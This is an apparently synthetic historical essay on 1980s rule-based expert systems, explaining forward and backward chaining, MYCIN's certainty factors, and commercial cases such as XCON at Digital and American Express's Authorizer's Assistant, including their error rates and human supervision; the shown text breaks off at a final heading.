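# Expert systems in industry and commerce in the 1980s, and the concern about their safety

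## What an expert system was and how it reached a conclusion

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow subject by applying the knowledge of human specialists. Its builders write that knowledge down, usually as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". Research on such programs began in the mid-1960s. *Rule-Based Expert Systems and Beyond* (Kingston, 1987), an introduction for an accountants' conference in Glasgow, estimates that they took about twenty years to reach the market. By then, commercial programs planned audits, advised on whether to give credit, and explained the details of Statutory Sick Pay, which British employers owe to staff who are ill.

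The name "expert system" implied a high level of ability. Kingston held that the program had to do a task usually done by a human expert, and do it at an expert's level. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described programs that apply substantial knowledge of specific areas of expertise, and took the word "expert" to imply real competence as well as a narrow specialism. They also thought that the terms "expert system" and "artificial intelligence" were feeding unrealistic expectations. Many British writers avoided the problem by writing "knowledge-based system", which does not imply that the program equals a human expert.

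### Three laboratory programs

The commercial systems grew out of university and institute research, and three programs from that research appear repeatedly in the 1980s literature.

DENDRAL, begun at Stanford University in 1965, was a program for working out the structure of an organic molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer produces this spectrum by breaking a compound into fragments and recording their masses. Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969), in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, described the task as finding the most plausible hypothesis about the molecule's structure. The same atoms can fit together in a vast number of ways, so the program used chemists' knowledge of how molecules break apart to discard most of the candidates. It then predicted a spectrum for each remaining candidate and ranked the candidates by how well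 these predictions matched the real spectrum. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, a retrospective on their own project, called it the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation.

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues built MYCIN, also at Stanford, in the early 1970s. It used several hundred rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections, at first blood infections and later meningitis, and to recommend antibiotics. It did well in a formal comparison with specialists, but doctors never used it in routine care. Its influence came mostly from its design, which later builders copied for subjects outside medicine.

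SRI International, a research institute in California, developed PROSPECTOR for mineral exploration in the second half of the 1970s. Geologists described each type of ore deposit as a network linking field observations to the conditions under which it forms. A user answered questions about a site on a scale from −5 to 5, and the program revised the odds that the site matched one of these types.

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, worked on DENDRAL from the start. Nils Nilsson, who interviewed him for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), introduced him as "the father of expert systems". Feigenbaum concluded from this research that a program performs well mainly because of the knowledge it contains about its subject, and only secondarily because of the power of its reasoning method. Some earlier researchers in artificial intelligence, by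 contrast, had looked for problem-solving methods general enough to work on almost anything. If Feigenbaum was right, a fairly simple reasoning program could do valuable work once somebody had supplied enough specialist knowledge.

Supplying an expert system's knowledge was the job of the "knowledge engineer". Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described this person as someone who brings the tools of AI research to problems that need an expert's knowledge. The knowledge engineer has to acquire that knowledge, find a way to represent it, and use it to construct and explain a line of reasoning. In practice this meant interviewing a specialist at length, then drafting and redrafting rules. If a system's performance comes from its knowledge, so do many of its failures, and a better reasoning program will not make up for a rule that the specialist forgot to mention.

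### Rules, facts and the program that applies them

Kingston divided the knowledge a person brings to a problem into three sorts: facts about the world, strategies for solving problems in a particular area, and strategies for solving problems in general. Builders laid out rule-based systems in much the same way. The rules hold the strategies for the particular area, and a small database holds the facts of the case in hand. A separate program, the inference engine, contains the general strategy for selecting and applying rules. The stored rules and facts about the subject make up the knowledge base.

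One of Kingston's examples shows what a rule looked like to the people who wrote it: if a dealer has executed more than 20 deals in a share today, and the price of that share has changed by less than 3 pence, then conclude that the dealer may be breaching the Financial Services Act, and investigate how much commission he gets on each deal. Someone used their judgement to choose the thresholds of 20 deals and 3 pence. In a conventional program they might be hard to find in the middle of a long procedure, but here a compliance officer who knows nothing about programming can read them and say that 20 is too low.

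### A worked diagnosis

Suppose that a factory wants help with faults in its water pumps, and that a knowledge engineer has got four rules out of the senior fitter. (The rules and numbers are invented, and the "strength" after each rule can wait for a moment.)

- Rule 1: IF the oil level is low AND the bearing housing is hot, THEN the bearing lacks lubrication (strength 0.8).
- Rule 2: IF the bearing lacks lubrication AND the pump is vibrating, THEN the bearing is worn (strength 0.75).
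- Rule 3: IF there are metal particles in the oil, THEN the bearing is worn (strength 0.5).
- Rule 4: IF the inlet pressure is low AND the water flow is low, THEN the inlet filter is blocked (strength 0.9).

Forward chaining starts from the data. A technician enters four observations: low oil, a hot housing, vibration, and metal particles in the oil. The inference engine compares these facts with the conditions of every rule. Both conditions of Rule 1 hold, so the engine adds to the database the fact that the bearing lacks lubrication. Rule 3 also applies and gives some support to the conclusion that the bearing is worn. On the next pass, the lack of lubrication and the vibration together satisfy Rule 2, which supports the same conclusion. Rule 4 never applies, because nobody has entered anything about pressure or flow. The engine stops when a pass produces nothing new.

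Backward chaining starts from a hypothesis and works towards the data. If the hypothesis is that the bearing is worn, the engine finds the two rules that could establish it, Rules 2 and 3, and begins with Rule 2. Rule 2 requires that the bearing lack lubrication. The database has no entry on this, so establishing the lack of lubrication becomes a new goal. Rule 1 could establish it, but it depends on the oil level, which no rule can establish, so the program asks the technician whether the oil level is low. If the answer is yes, the program asks about the temperature of the housing, then about vibration, and finally, for Rule 3, about metal particles.

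The technician gets the same diagnosis after answering only the questions relevant to it. The program does not ask about inlet pressure unless it goes on to check the filter. Kingston pointed to this as a typical feature: each question is attached to a rule, and the user sees it only if that rule becomes relevant. The answers also affect which questions follow. If the oil level is normal, Rule 1 fails, Rule 2 fails with it, and the program can skip the questions about the housing and the vibration and go straight to the metal particles.

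MYCIN used backward chaining, which suits a consultation where each answer takes someone's time or requires a laboratory test. Forward chaining fits better where data arrive without being requested, as from instruments, and where nobody knows in advance which hypothesis to pursue.

### Certainty factors

Specialists rarely have proof. Metal particles in the oil, for example, suggest that a bearing is worn but do not prove it. MYCIN represented this uncertainty with certainty factors, numbers from −1 to 1 for how strongly the evidence opposes or supports a conclusion, with 0 for no evidence either way. Each rule also had a number, which was the specialist's judgement of how strongly its conditions, if certain, would support its conclusion.

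The calculation has two steps. To find what a single rule contributes, take the weakest of the conditions that AND joins and multiply it by the rule's strength. Suppose the technician is certain about the oil level, the hot housing and the metal particles (1.0 each), and fairly sure about the vibration (0.9). Rule 1 then gives 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 for the lack of lubrication. The conditions of Rule 2 now stand at 0.8 and 0.9. The weaker is 0.8, and the rule contributes 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to the conclusion that the bearing is worn. Rule 3 contributes 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. (MYCIN also had a cut-off: a condition at 0.2 or below counted as not satisfied, so that long chains of feeble evidence did not clutter the result.)

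When two rules both support a conclusion, the second step combines them:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Combining 0.6 and 0.5 this way gives 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first result is 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. The order makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.8. A third rule worth 0.4 would bring the total to 0.88. Further support always raises the total, but never above 1.

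Conflicting evidence was harder to handle. MYCIN at first combined the supporting evidence into one number and the opposing evidence into another, then subtracted the second from the first. Several rules might together bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of −0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, which the builders thought was wrong. A later version divided the result by 1 minus the smaller of the two magnitudes. In this case that gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.995, so the opposing rule hardly counts. Neither answer is obviously correct, and the formula was a design decision about how much weight to give opposing evidence.

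The 0.8 for the worn bearing is a certainty factor rather than an ordinary probability. It does not come from counting how many pumps with these symptoms had worn bearings. MYCIN's builders had moved away from probabilities partly because doctors who rated a finding's support for a diagnosis at 0.7 would not agree that it also counted against the diagnosis at 0.3. Certainty factors let the builders record support for a diagnosis without implying evidence against it, though critics soon questioned what exactly the numbers meant.

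### Why builders kept the rules apart from the program

In a conventional language such as COBOL, the programmer has to specify the order in which everything happens. An inference engine uses a rule only when the case requires it, so each rule is comparatively independent of the others. Builders therefore expected that a knowledge engineer could extend the pump adviser to seals by adding rules about seals and leaving the rest alone. They also expected that a fitter could read the rules and object to one of them. Finally, they expected to reuse the engine for other subjects by adding knowledge to a shell, which Kingston describes as a rule-based expert system without any knowledge.

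The separation also made the explanation facility possible. Because the engine works through discrete, readable rules, it can record which ones it has applied. A MYCIN user could type WHY to see the rule that had prompted a question, or HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. On the pump adviser, typing WHY at the question about oil would show Rule 1 and a note that its result feeds Rule 2. Typing HOW at the end would list Rules 2 and 3 and their contributions of 0.6 and 0.5. A technician who knew that the maker had just switched to an oil that sheds harmless metallic flecks could then discount Rule 3 and keep the rest.

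Such an explanation lists the rules the system used but does not explain how a pump works. Lack of lubrication causes wear and metal particles result from it, yet Rules 2 and 3 have the same form, so the trace presents them in the same way. Kingston listed among the method's limitations that an unordered set of rules leaves out the structure of cause and effect, which makes sensible causal explanations hard to give. As a remedy, he described building an explicit model of the process and reasoning from that. This gave clear explanations and usually accurate reasoning, but it required a great deal of computing and was of little use where nobody knew the causes.

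The promise of easy extension also had a limit. Kingston made it for small systems "at least", and reported that in larger ones the rules stop being independent, especially under forward chaining, where a new rule can have side effects throughout the program. Suppose a colleague working on filters adds a fifth rule to the pump adviser: if the inlet filter is blocked, then the pump is vibrating. The rule is reasonable engineering, but vibration is also a condition of Rule 2. On a pump with a blocked filter, low oil and a hot housing, the engine will now infer vibration and go on to find support for a worn bearing, although nobody has felt the pump shake. The colleague never changed the rules about bearings and had no reason to reread them. Kingston wrote that programmers usually responded by restricting the order in which rules could run, which brought back some of the explicit control that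 the rules had let them do without.

### Advising, checking and acting

The same rules can serve different arrangements between a program and the people around it. A program *advises* when it makes a recommendation and a person decides. The audit planner in Kingston's list did this. It asked for details of the client and for the audit manager's own views, then proposed how to use the staff's time. Kingston also described a prototype adviser for nuclear power plants, which pointed the operator to the underlying cause when many alarms went off together. He noted that there were 500 alarms in the first minute of the Three Mile Island accident. Advice can therefore concern very dangerous matters and reach someone who has very little time to weigh it.

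A program *checks* when it looks for mistakes in work a person has already done. The Bank of America had a system that searched for errors in the seven most important forms of letters of credit, which are a bank's promises to pay a seller once the right documents arrive. Answering all the system's questions took longer than checking the forms by hand, so the bank used it mostly for training. If a checking program misses an error, the person's work stays as it was, but the program does harm if people grow less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

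A program *acts* when its conclusion takes effect without a person deciding first, and in the debates of the 1980s this made a system autonomous. Acting required no new kind of reasoning, since Kingston's template for a typical rule already allowed either a conclusion to draw or an action to execute after the word THEN. With the pump adviser, a technician who reads "bearing worn, 0.8" can listen to the pump before shutting down the line. If an engineer wires the output to the pump's switch instead, someone has to decide in advance whether 0.8 is enough to stop the pump, and a misread oil gauge affects the motor directly.

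## How expert systems passed from laboratories to companies

In 1983 a company that wanted an expert system had little to buy and few people to hire. The London consultancy Butler Cox ran a research service for large organisations, the Butler Cox Foundation, whose *Expert Systems* (1983) put the cost of a typical system at perhaps a million dollars or more. By 1987, when the Foundation published its follow-up, *Expert Systems in Business*, some shells cost a few hundred dollars and ran on an office microcomputer. In the meantime some researchers had left their laboratories to sell the method, and large companies had begun to hire or train their own builders.

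### Researchers start companies

Many of the people behind the laboratory programs went into business. The Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2019), a reunion transcript, links Feigenbaum with two of the new firms, Teknowledge and IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp). In 1983 both had offices on University Avenue in Palo Alto, near Stanford. Peter Hart, who had worked on PROSPECTOR, represented Syntelligence at the reunion. Syntelligence sold advisory programs to insurers and banks. Inference Corporation set up in Los Angeles. Carnegie Group grew out of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and by 1987 its staff included John McDermott, who had developed XCON, Digital Equipment Corporation's program for configuring computer orders.

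These firms sold their staff's time as well as software. Butler Cox sent a questionnaire to 80 suppliers in Europe and got 20 replies. Excluding one that also sold hardware, the respondents got 55 per cent of their revenue from software, 25 per cent from building applications for customers, and the rest from consultancy, training and other services. Twelve of the 20 had fewer than 20 professional staff. Customers who bought a tool often also had to buy the skill to use it, which few people had.

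Professors' reputations helped expert-system companies raise money. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a financial analyst's recollections, describes Teknowledge as the most hyped of these companies and says that well-known Stanford professors were behind it, most notably Feigenbaum. The analyst earned a record bonus for helping Teknowledge raise funds, but thought in retrospect that the company had done little about the technology's underlying problems.

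### What the companies sold

The simplest product was the shell. Researchers at Stanford had made one, EMYCIN, by taking the medical rules out of MYCIN. Teknowledge and many other suppliers sold shells of this kind. A shell came with a fixed strategy for applying rules, so it worked best on problems like the one the original system had solved, such as a diagnosis that a user could reach by answering questions.

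IntelliCorp's KEE and Inference's ART gave programmers many more features, and cost far more. Kingston (1989) described in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* how the consultancy PA Computers and Telecommunications used KEE to build ESCORT, an adviser on alarms in process plants. The builders represented each of the plant's components and the connections between them, so that the program could work out which alarms a given fault would set off.

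The British consultancy Robson Rhodes used Xi Plus, a shell from Expertech, to write one of the cheaper systems, which advised managers on dismissing staff. A manager answered questions about the employee, and the program assessed whether an industrial tribunal was likely to find the dismissal unfair and how much compensation the company might owe. Kingston reported that the program took four person-months to develop and had sold more than 100 copies by mid-1988.

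### From Lisp machines to ordinary computers

AI researchers in the United States mostly wrote in Lisp, a programming language for manipulating symbols, and firms such as Symbolics and Xerox made workstations designed to run it. Bobrow and colleagues called the style of work these machines encouraged "exploratory programming", in which builders develop the specification and the program together. They thought programming directly in Lisp was appropriate where efficiency mattered most and the knowledge base was small and seldom changed. Few companies could expect their tax or credit rules to meet these conditions, which was one argument for using a shell or toolkit instead.

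Lisp machines were expensive, and they were separate from the mainframes that held a company's records. According to Butler Cox, the older development software cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the special hardware cost about as much. Of the 79 products that the 20 European suppliers offered in 1987, 34 ran on microcomputers and six on mainframes. Forty per cent of the products for personal computers cost less than $1,000, while those for Lisp machines started at $10,000. Fewer than 6 per cent of the companies that answered Butler Cox's separate survey of its members used specialised AI hardware.

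d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, who surveyed British systems, came to a similar view. They cited Tim Johnson of the research firm Ovum, who had found that American workstation software made very little impact on British business, where home-grown shells for personal computers dominated. Paul Harmon, who edited a newsletter for managers and developers of expert systems, reviewed the American market of 1989 in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* He found few buyers for Lisp tools and thought that tools for mainframes were ahead. The number of tool vendors had already shrunk in 1987 and 1988. Harmon admitted that his method was "less than scientific", since it relied heavily on what vendors told him about their own sales.

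The move to mainframes also brought large computer manufacturers into the business. IBM marketed a product named ESE. Some employees who had worked on it had meanwhile lost patience with IBM's progress and left to develop a competitor, AION, which ran on both IBM mainframes and PCs.

### Groups inside companies

Some companies built up expertise of their own. The accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand found that its American tax experts were spending most of their time on simple questions. It paid about $1 million for ExperTax, a system that let general accounting and auditing staff handle those questions and leave the difficult ones to the experts. The firm also had to write its own shell, because it needed one that handled questionnaires easily. Butler Cox counted consistency among the benefits: branch offices could easily read the complicated tax laws in different ways, and the system gave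 all of them the same reading. (If that reading was wrong, of course, every office now had the same wrong reading.)

In the United States, most expert system projects ran largely outside the department that managed the company's computers, as early microcomputer projects had. In Europe, the computer department usually led or at least coordinated them. A group outside the computer department could start quickly because it did not have to wait its turn. But someone eventually had to connect the program to the company's data and keep its rules up to date, and the people who normally did that work had not helped build it.

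### Governments

At a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, Japan announced a national project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers, in which expert systems were to play an important part. The consultancy Butler Cox told its members in 1983 to expect results in perhaps ten years. In 1987 it said that the Japanese announcement had given the real impetus to heavy public and private investment in expert systems. Britain set up the Alvey programme to sponsor research in advanced computing, and the European Community had its Esprit programme. Eleven American computer suppliers paid for a joint research company, MCC, and the US Defense Department supported similar research through its Strategic Computing programme.

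Alvey also introduced ordinary companies to expert systems by encouraging clubs in which firms from one industry shared the cost and the lessons of a trial system. Insurers had a club named Aries, and in 1987 Legal & General was still working with it on a program to assess fire risks.

The effect of these programmes on everyday business is harder to see than their effect on research budgets. More than half of the products that suppliers in Japan offered came originally from the United States. A survey by d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, which began as work for Alvey, found the British systems already in operation "relatively simple in form and scope". They thought this could help correct executives' misconceptions about expert systems, but wanted companies to treat simple systems as a step towards more significant ones. In May 1987 Brian Oakley, the head of Alvey, said he had had to lower his forecast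 for the 1990 market, and some in the industry already feared an "AI winter".

### How many systems were in use

Within about four years, published counts of expert systems rose from a few dozen to several thousand. Some of that growth was real, but the people counting had different interests and different ideas of what to count. A prototype shows that the approach works on cases its builders have chosen. In a field test, some intended users try the program on their own cases. In routine use, people rely on the program in their ordinary work.

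In 1983 the consultancy Butler Cox drew on discussions with more than 20 specialists to list 41 systems, including research programs. It judged that only one, R1 (later known as XCON), had made a genuine commercial impact. According to the 1987 report, the consultancy had found only "a handful" of commercial projects in ordinary business at that time, and for the most part only other specialists could use the programs.

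Bruce Buchanan, who had worked on DENDRAL, compiled the next list. His *Expert Systems: Working Systems and the Research Literature* (1986) named about sixty systems that had left the laboratory for "field test and routine use". The count includes systems in field tests, so the number in routine use may have been lower. Buchanan also worried that companies were drawing people away from academic research, and that the field would learn little from the applied systems unless somebody experimented with and analysed them.

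Others gave much larger numbers. According to a museum display of 1985–86, which survives as the Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems Wall*, industry was using several hundred expert systems, though the display described only some of them. Harmon compiled "Expert Systems in Use", the appendix to Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Nii (1988), *The Rise of the Expert Company*. The book, which has chapters on companies such as Du Pont, Canon and Schlumberger, was written to show that expert systems paid for themselves. Harmon knew the expert systems business well, but he also earned part of his income from it.

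The largest number came from the 20 suppliers who replied to the consultancy Butler Cox in 1987. They claimed that customers were using their products in 4,400 applications, but two suppliers accounted for 3,500 of these. Without those, Butler Cox still counted 900. It added that nearly a third of the applications contained at least 5,000 rules or the equivalent. This is hard to believe, because XCON had 8,000 rules after years of work by a large company, and about 80 per cent of the suppliers' applications ran on microcomputers. Butler Cox concluded more modestly that hundreds, if not thousands, of applications were beginning to bring some benefit, and only a few a substantial one.

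Surveys of companies show better how far expert systems had spread, because they separate systems in operation from trials. Butler Cox printed its own survey results beside those of two other surveys, one by the consultancy Pactel with a business computing magazine and one by JIPDEC, a Japanese organisation.

| Survey | Companies | In operation | Pilot, experiment or development | Considering | Not started |
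|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Cox members, early 1987 | 104 | 13% | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Pactel, United Kingdom, March 1987 | 257 | 13% | 25% | 30% | 32% |
| JIPDEC, Japan, April 1986 | 203 | 5% | 20% | 45% | 30% |

Butler Cox's members were mostly large organisations that paid for advice on new technology. They ran far more trials than the companies in the Pactel survey, which included more small firms, but the same share, 13 per cent, had a system in operation. Keenness and money evidently helped companies reach the pilot stage, but at the start of 1987 had not yet made them more likely to have a working system. The Japanese survey is almost a year older, a long time in a market that was growing so quickly.

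Butler Cox ranked defence first among sectors, though it called this an informed estimate because so much of the work was secret. Manufacturing came second and financial services third. Within manufacturing, process industries such as chemicals were ahead of makers of separate goods. Public administration and utilities were at an earlier stage, and the researchers were surprised to find very few systems in retailing. Some sectors were moving quickly. A Coopers & Lybrand study of the 100 largest American insurers found that the number that had not begun work on expert systems fell from 65 in 1986 to 21 in 1987.

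The United States had the most experiments and the best-known successes. Some American office projects cost several million dollars, but hardly any in Europe cost that much without a government subsidy. Butler Cox nevertheless thought that European users were at most a year or two behind. It thought other consultants had mistaken American suppliers' lead of several years for a lead among users. It placed Japanese companies behind European ones.

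### The Dipmeter Advisor

Schlumberger, which takes measurements in oil wells, developed one of the best-known industrial systems in its own research laboratory. A dipmeter is an instrument that a crew lowers into a well. Its pads press against the wall of the hole and record the electrical properties of the rock on several sides at once. The pads cross a tilted layer at slightly different depths, and a computer can calculate the angle and direction of the tilt from these differences. A specialist then studies how the tilt changes with depth and infers what lies around the well, perhaps a fault or a buried river channel. This helps an oil company decide where to drill next.

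*The DIPMETER ADVISOR*, a 1981 paper on the prototype, described a program that combined rule-based reasoning with earlier work on signal interpretation. According to Spec2000's *Dipmeter Advisor*, an account for well-log analysts, the program's input consisted of dipmeter patterns, measurements from other instruments and knowledge of the local geology. The program first had to turn curves into statements that a rule could use, such as that the tilt increases steadily over a certain stretch of the well. Separate sets of rules then dealt with the structure of the rock and how its layers had formed. The inference engine chained forward from the data, and when several rules applied at once, it used their order to choose which to apply first.

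The program displayed its geological interpretation on a workstation with the measurements. A specialist in dipmeter data worked through the analysis using menus and made the final decision about what it meant. The knowledge base held only about 90 rules. Much of the system consisted of programs for recognising patterns and drawing graphics, which a specialist needed to judge the conclusions against the data.

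Schlumberger's Reid Smith used the project as a case study in *On the Development of Commercial Expert Systems* (1984). Smith argued that building a rough version early and refining it repeatedly sped up development, and that a project needed different kinds of people at different stages. The system reached field sites in several countries, including Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia. According to Spec2000, Schlumberger used it as a test-bed for further development and for some consulting. A list of systems "in use" could fairly include it, but readers might wrongly assume that every Schlumberger office depended on it.

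### The Authorizer's Assistant

American Express set no fixed spending limit on its charge cards, so it had to judge unusual purchases one at a time while the customer waited in the shop. A mainframe approved most charges using statistical criteria. The rest went to about 300 human authorisers at four locations, who might have to consult up to 13 databases to decide. An earlier AI project at the company had failed. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, reported that the project was too broad and that the company abandoned it amid accusations that the vendor had promised too much.

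Work on the Authorizer's Assistant began in mid-1985. American Express and Inference built it with ART on a Symbolics machine and had a prototype by April 1986. According to Butler Cox, connecting the incompatible machines and programs was harder than writing the rules.

The system used the cardholder's record of past transactions and other information that it fetched from the company's computers. If that was not enough, it suggested polite questions for the authoriser to ask the customer by telephone. It then assessed the cardholder's creditworthiness and recommended approving or declining the charge. Another screen listed the conclusions behind the assessment and the company policy that justified each one. Kingston noted that the company changed its credit policy several times during development, and that ART made the rules easy to modify.

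In tests the system made the correct decision in about 96 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for human authorisers. Neither Butler Cox nor Kingston explained who decided which answers were correct. Kingston also reported that the program could not draw conclusions from the name of the shop or restaurant where the customer was presenting the card, or make allowances for a customer's sudden family emergency. An authoriser could do both if they still thought about the case after reading the recommendation.

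In 1987, the Authorizer's Assistant advised a person at a terminal, who made the final decision. By 1992, it settled some charges autonomously and sent the rest to an authoriser with advice, according to *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), a paper by American Express and Inference staff.

The paper's main subject was a second system, which advised the company's analysts on accounts that looked risky. Managers could use a control panel to give the program more authority to resolve certain cases by itself when the workload was unexpectedly high, so the amount of human checking could depend on how busy the office was.

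Published dates for American Express's Authorizer's Assistant differ. Butler Cox reported that it was in live operation in January 1987, Kingston expected full deployment during 1988, and Dzierzanowski and colleagues dated production across the United States to November 1989. The writers probably had different stages in mind, since the company ran a pilot before moving the system onto its IBM mainframes. Dr. Dobb's reported that the system did the work of 700 authorisers, more than twice the number the company had employed in 1987, so the figure presumably includes people the company would otherwise have had to hire as business grew.

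### What became of the early systems

BizRules, a consultant's website, later reported that the Authorizer's Assistant had been running since 1988 and had more than 3,000 core rules, citing a conversation with the American Express director in charge. Most early commercial systems did not last as long. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to find out what had happened to a subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. By 1992, about a third of these were still thriving, and companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

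The survival rate for all the systems that companies started must have been even lower, because the sample included only those developed enough by 1987 to be listed in a catalogue. American Express's failed first project probably would not have qualified. The market as a whole also disappointed investors. Gill noted that sales were only about a tenth of the $4 billion predicted.

According to Gill, the most important reasons for the short lives of many systems appeared to be managerial: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company's priorities changed, or nobody managed the move from development to maintenance. Gill concluded that poor technical performance and missed economic targets did not account for the short lives. The managerial explanations came from the companies, whose managers may have been more willing to report that developers had left than that a system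 gave bad advice. But they fit what Butler Cox had seen in the United States, where many projects were developed outside the department that would normally have maintained them.

American Express took precautions against this with its second system. Dzierzanowski and colleagues reported that members of the company's regular software organisation joined the project team during development, and that the organisation then took over all changes to the rules.

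## XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation: a system in daily use

Digital Equipment Corporation had to hand an expert system over to its own staff several years before American Express did. John McDermott's program, called R1 at Carnegie Mellon University and XCON at Digital, went into regular use in January 1980 and was still growing in 1987. The people who built and maintained it wrote fairly openly about its mistakes.

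### Turning an order into a computer

Digital let customers choose from a large range of components, while most computer makers sold a few standard systems with a limited choice of extras. As a result, as McDermott explained in *The Formative Years* (1981), most of the systems Digital sold were one of a kind. A typical VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, chosen from about 420. At the plants where Digital assembled and tested its machines, employees called technical editors worked out how each order fitted together and drew diagrams for the technicians who built it.

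Orders often lacked parts, and noticing this took detailed knowledge. McDermott (1980) explained in *R1*, a technical report on the program, that one "master" tape drive could support up to seven "slave" drives. An order for one master and eight slaves therefore needed an extra part, a formatter, to turn one of the slaves into a master. Orders could also lack space for the parts they included. A multiplexer, a circuit board for connecting terminals, needed both a slot in a box and panel space on the cabinet that held the box. If the panels were full and the order included no other cabinet, the configurer had to add one.

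Bobrow and colleagues counted R1 as Digital's fourth attempt to automate this work. They blamed the earlier failures partly on conventional programming, which made the programs hard to understand and change. Digital would not pay for another attempt until it had seen a prototype. In about three person-months, McDermott built one that could configure simple orders. He and his colleague had almost started with Digital's PDP-11 computers, which had looser constraints and more than ten times as many components as the computers they chose. He later thought that if they had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

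### How R1 chose its next step

R1 chained forward from the order. It looked up each component in a database, which recorded about eight properties for each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support. The inference engine then applied rules that added to the layout one piece at a time. One of them assigned disk drives to a massbus, a channel that connected disk and tape drives to the rest of the computer. In plain English it went roughly like this:

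- IF the current job is to distribute drives among the massbuses, AND a single-port disk drive still needs a place, AND no dual-port disk drives are waiting, AND the program has worked out how many devices each massbus should carry, AND one massbus already has a disk drive and has room for more, AND the program has identified the right cable, THEN assign the drive to that massbus.

A dual-port drive connects to two massbuses and should come before the single-port drives on each, so the rule's condition about dual-port drives prevents it from applying until all of them have been placed. The rule has no certainty factor because an engineer at Digital could usually say for certain whether a drive was allowed in a given position.

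The rule's first condition restricts it to one subtask. McDermott divided configuration into six subtasks: checking the order for serious problems, filling the processor cabinets, filling the boxes that held further circuit boards, mounting panels, arranging the equipment on the floor and choosing cables. Often several rules applied at once, and the engine preferred a rule that matched everything another rule matched and more, on the assumption that its author had written it for that special case. When no other rule applied, a default rule ended the subtask.

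McDermott had expected R1 to propose arrangements, test them and discard the bad ones. In practice it nearly always had enough knowledge to place each part acceptably the first time. The exception was the sequence of boards on the unibus, another channel for connecting devices. R1 first tried to fit the best sequence, then tried a less good one if space was short, and added another box to the order if neither fit.

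### Fifty test orders, then the factory

After a demonstration in April 1979, Digital agreed to support further work. McDermott was now committed to delivering, by the end of September, a program that could configure at least 75 per cent of orders correctly and that its builders could easily correct when it failed. He ran orders through R1, showed the results to experts and wrote new rules to address their objections. The number of rules tripled, and he was surprised that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

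Digital tested the program that October and November on the 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first configuration, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, and all but two concerned details finer than the human editors normally worked out. After every ten orders, McDermott or a Digital engineer fixed the faults and ran the failed orders again. McDermott's conference paper *R1* reported that the program then configured all of them correctly.

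The 12 mistakes in 50 orders do not translate into an accuracy of 76 per cent, because one order could contain several mistakes and the program kept changing during the test. The successful reruns show only that the repairs worked on the orders that had prompted them. Still, the experts were impressed, and thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses.

The plant's technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became R1's "supervisor". He examined its diagrams, passed the correct ones to the technicians and reported the faults. The program had taken over much of the editor's work, but a person still decided whether to build what it proposed.

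From May to December 1980, as the use of R1 spread to all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States, supervisors filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. This disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected after the test that R1 would soon configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly. McDermott explained that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still a very inexperienced configurer.

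### What went wrong

An engineer sorted the reports into five groups of roughly equal size. Four were real faults:

- The database described a component incorrectly.
- A rule was wrong.
- A rule or some other piece of configuration knowledge was missing.
- Someone had entered the order incorrectly.

In the remaining group, the person reporting the problem had misunderstood something and there was no fault. If no order had more than one report, about 8 per cent of all orders were reported by mistake and another 8 per cent went wrong because of bad input. The rules and component descriptions were at fault in about 24 per cent of orders. These figures are rough and leave out any errors that the supervisors missed.

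Sorting the reports mattered because different faults needed different repairs. If someone had entered the wrong width for a cabinet in the database, rewriting a rule would not fix the error. Bobrow and colleagues reported that Digital made a specific person responsible for each of the four kinds of real fault. That person might redesign a group of rules that interacted badly, or change the screens on which people entered orders.

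Some complaints were about the task itself. In July 1980 a plant manager told the builders that R1 was less helpful than it might be because it always completed incomplete orders. This shocked them because completing orders was one of the main reasons they had built it. But about 20 per cent of orders arrived incomplete, and the plant assembled what it could of these while someone asked the customer about the rest. A diagram that included parts the customer had not yet agreed to buy was no use for this. The builders changed R1 to configure such orders a second time, leaving out the components that lacked something they needed.

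Bobrow and colleagues wrote that Digital almost cancelled R1 three times. They blamed the expectations that came with the name, since people wanted an instant expert and the prototype was still making mistakes. McDermott remembered people as cautious but never hostile, partly because the project's spokesmen had worked hard to keep them from expecting too much. He worried that some of the program's supporters had not realised it would always make mistakes, as human experts do, and he wondered whether any large corporation was emotionally ready to give significant responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

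In this job, mistakes were usually expensive and seldom dangerous. A bad configuration might leave a technician without a cable or with a board that had no slot. Installation was then delayed until the parts arrived, and so was Digital's payment, because customers paid only once their machines were working. Before a customer used the computer, a supervisor also read the program's diagram and technicians tried to build the machine from it. A wrong layout tends to become obvious during assembly. XCON's tolerable record despite a considerable error rate is therefore weak evidence about how a similar program would perform where the first sign of a mistake is the harm it causes, as it can be with a wrong dose of a drug.

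### Orders processed and orders configured correctly

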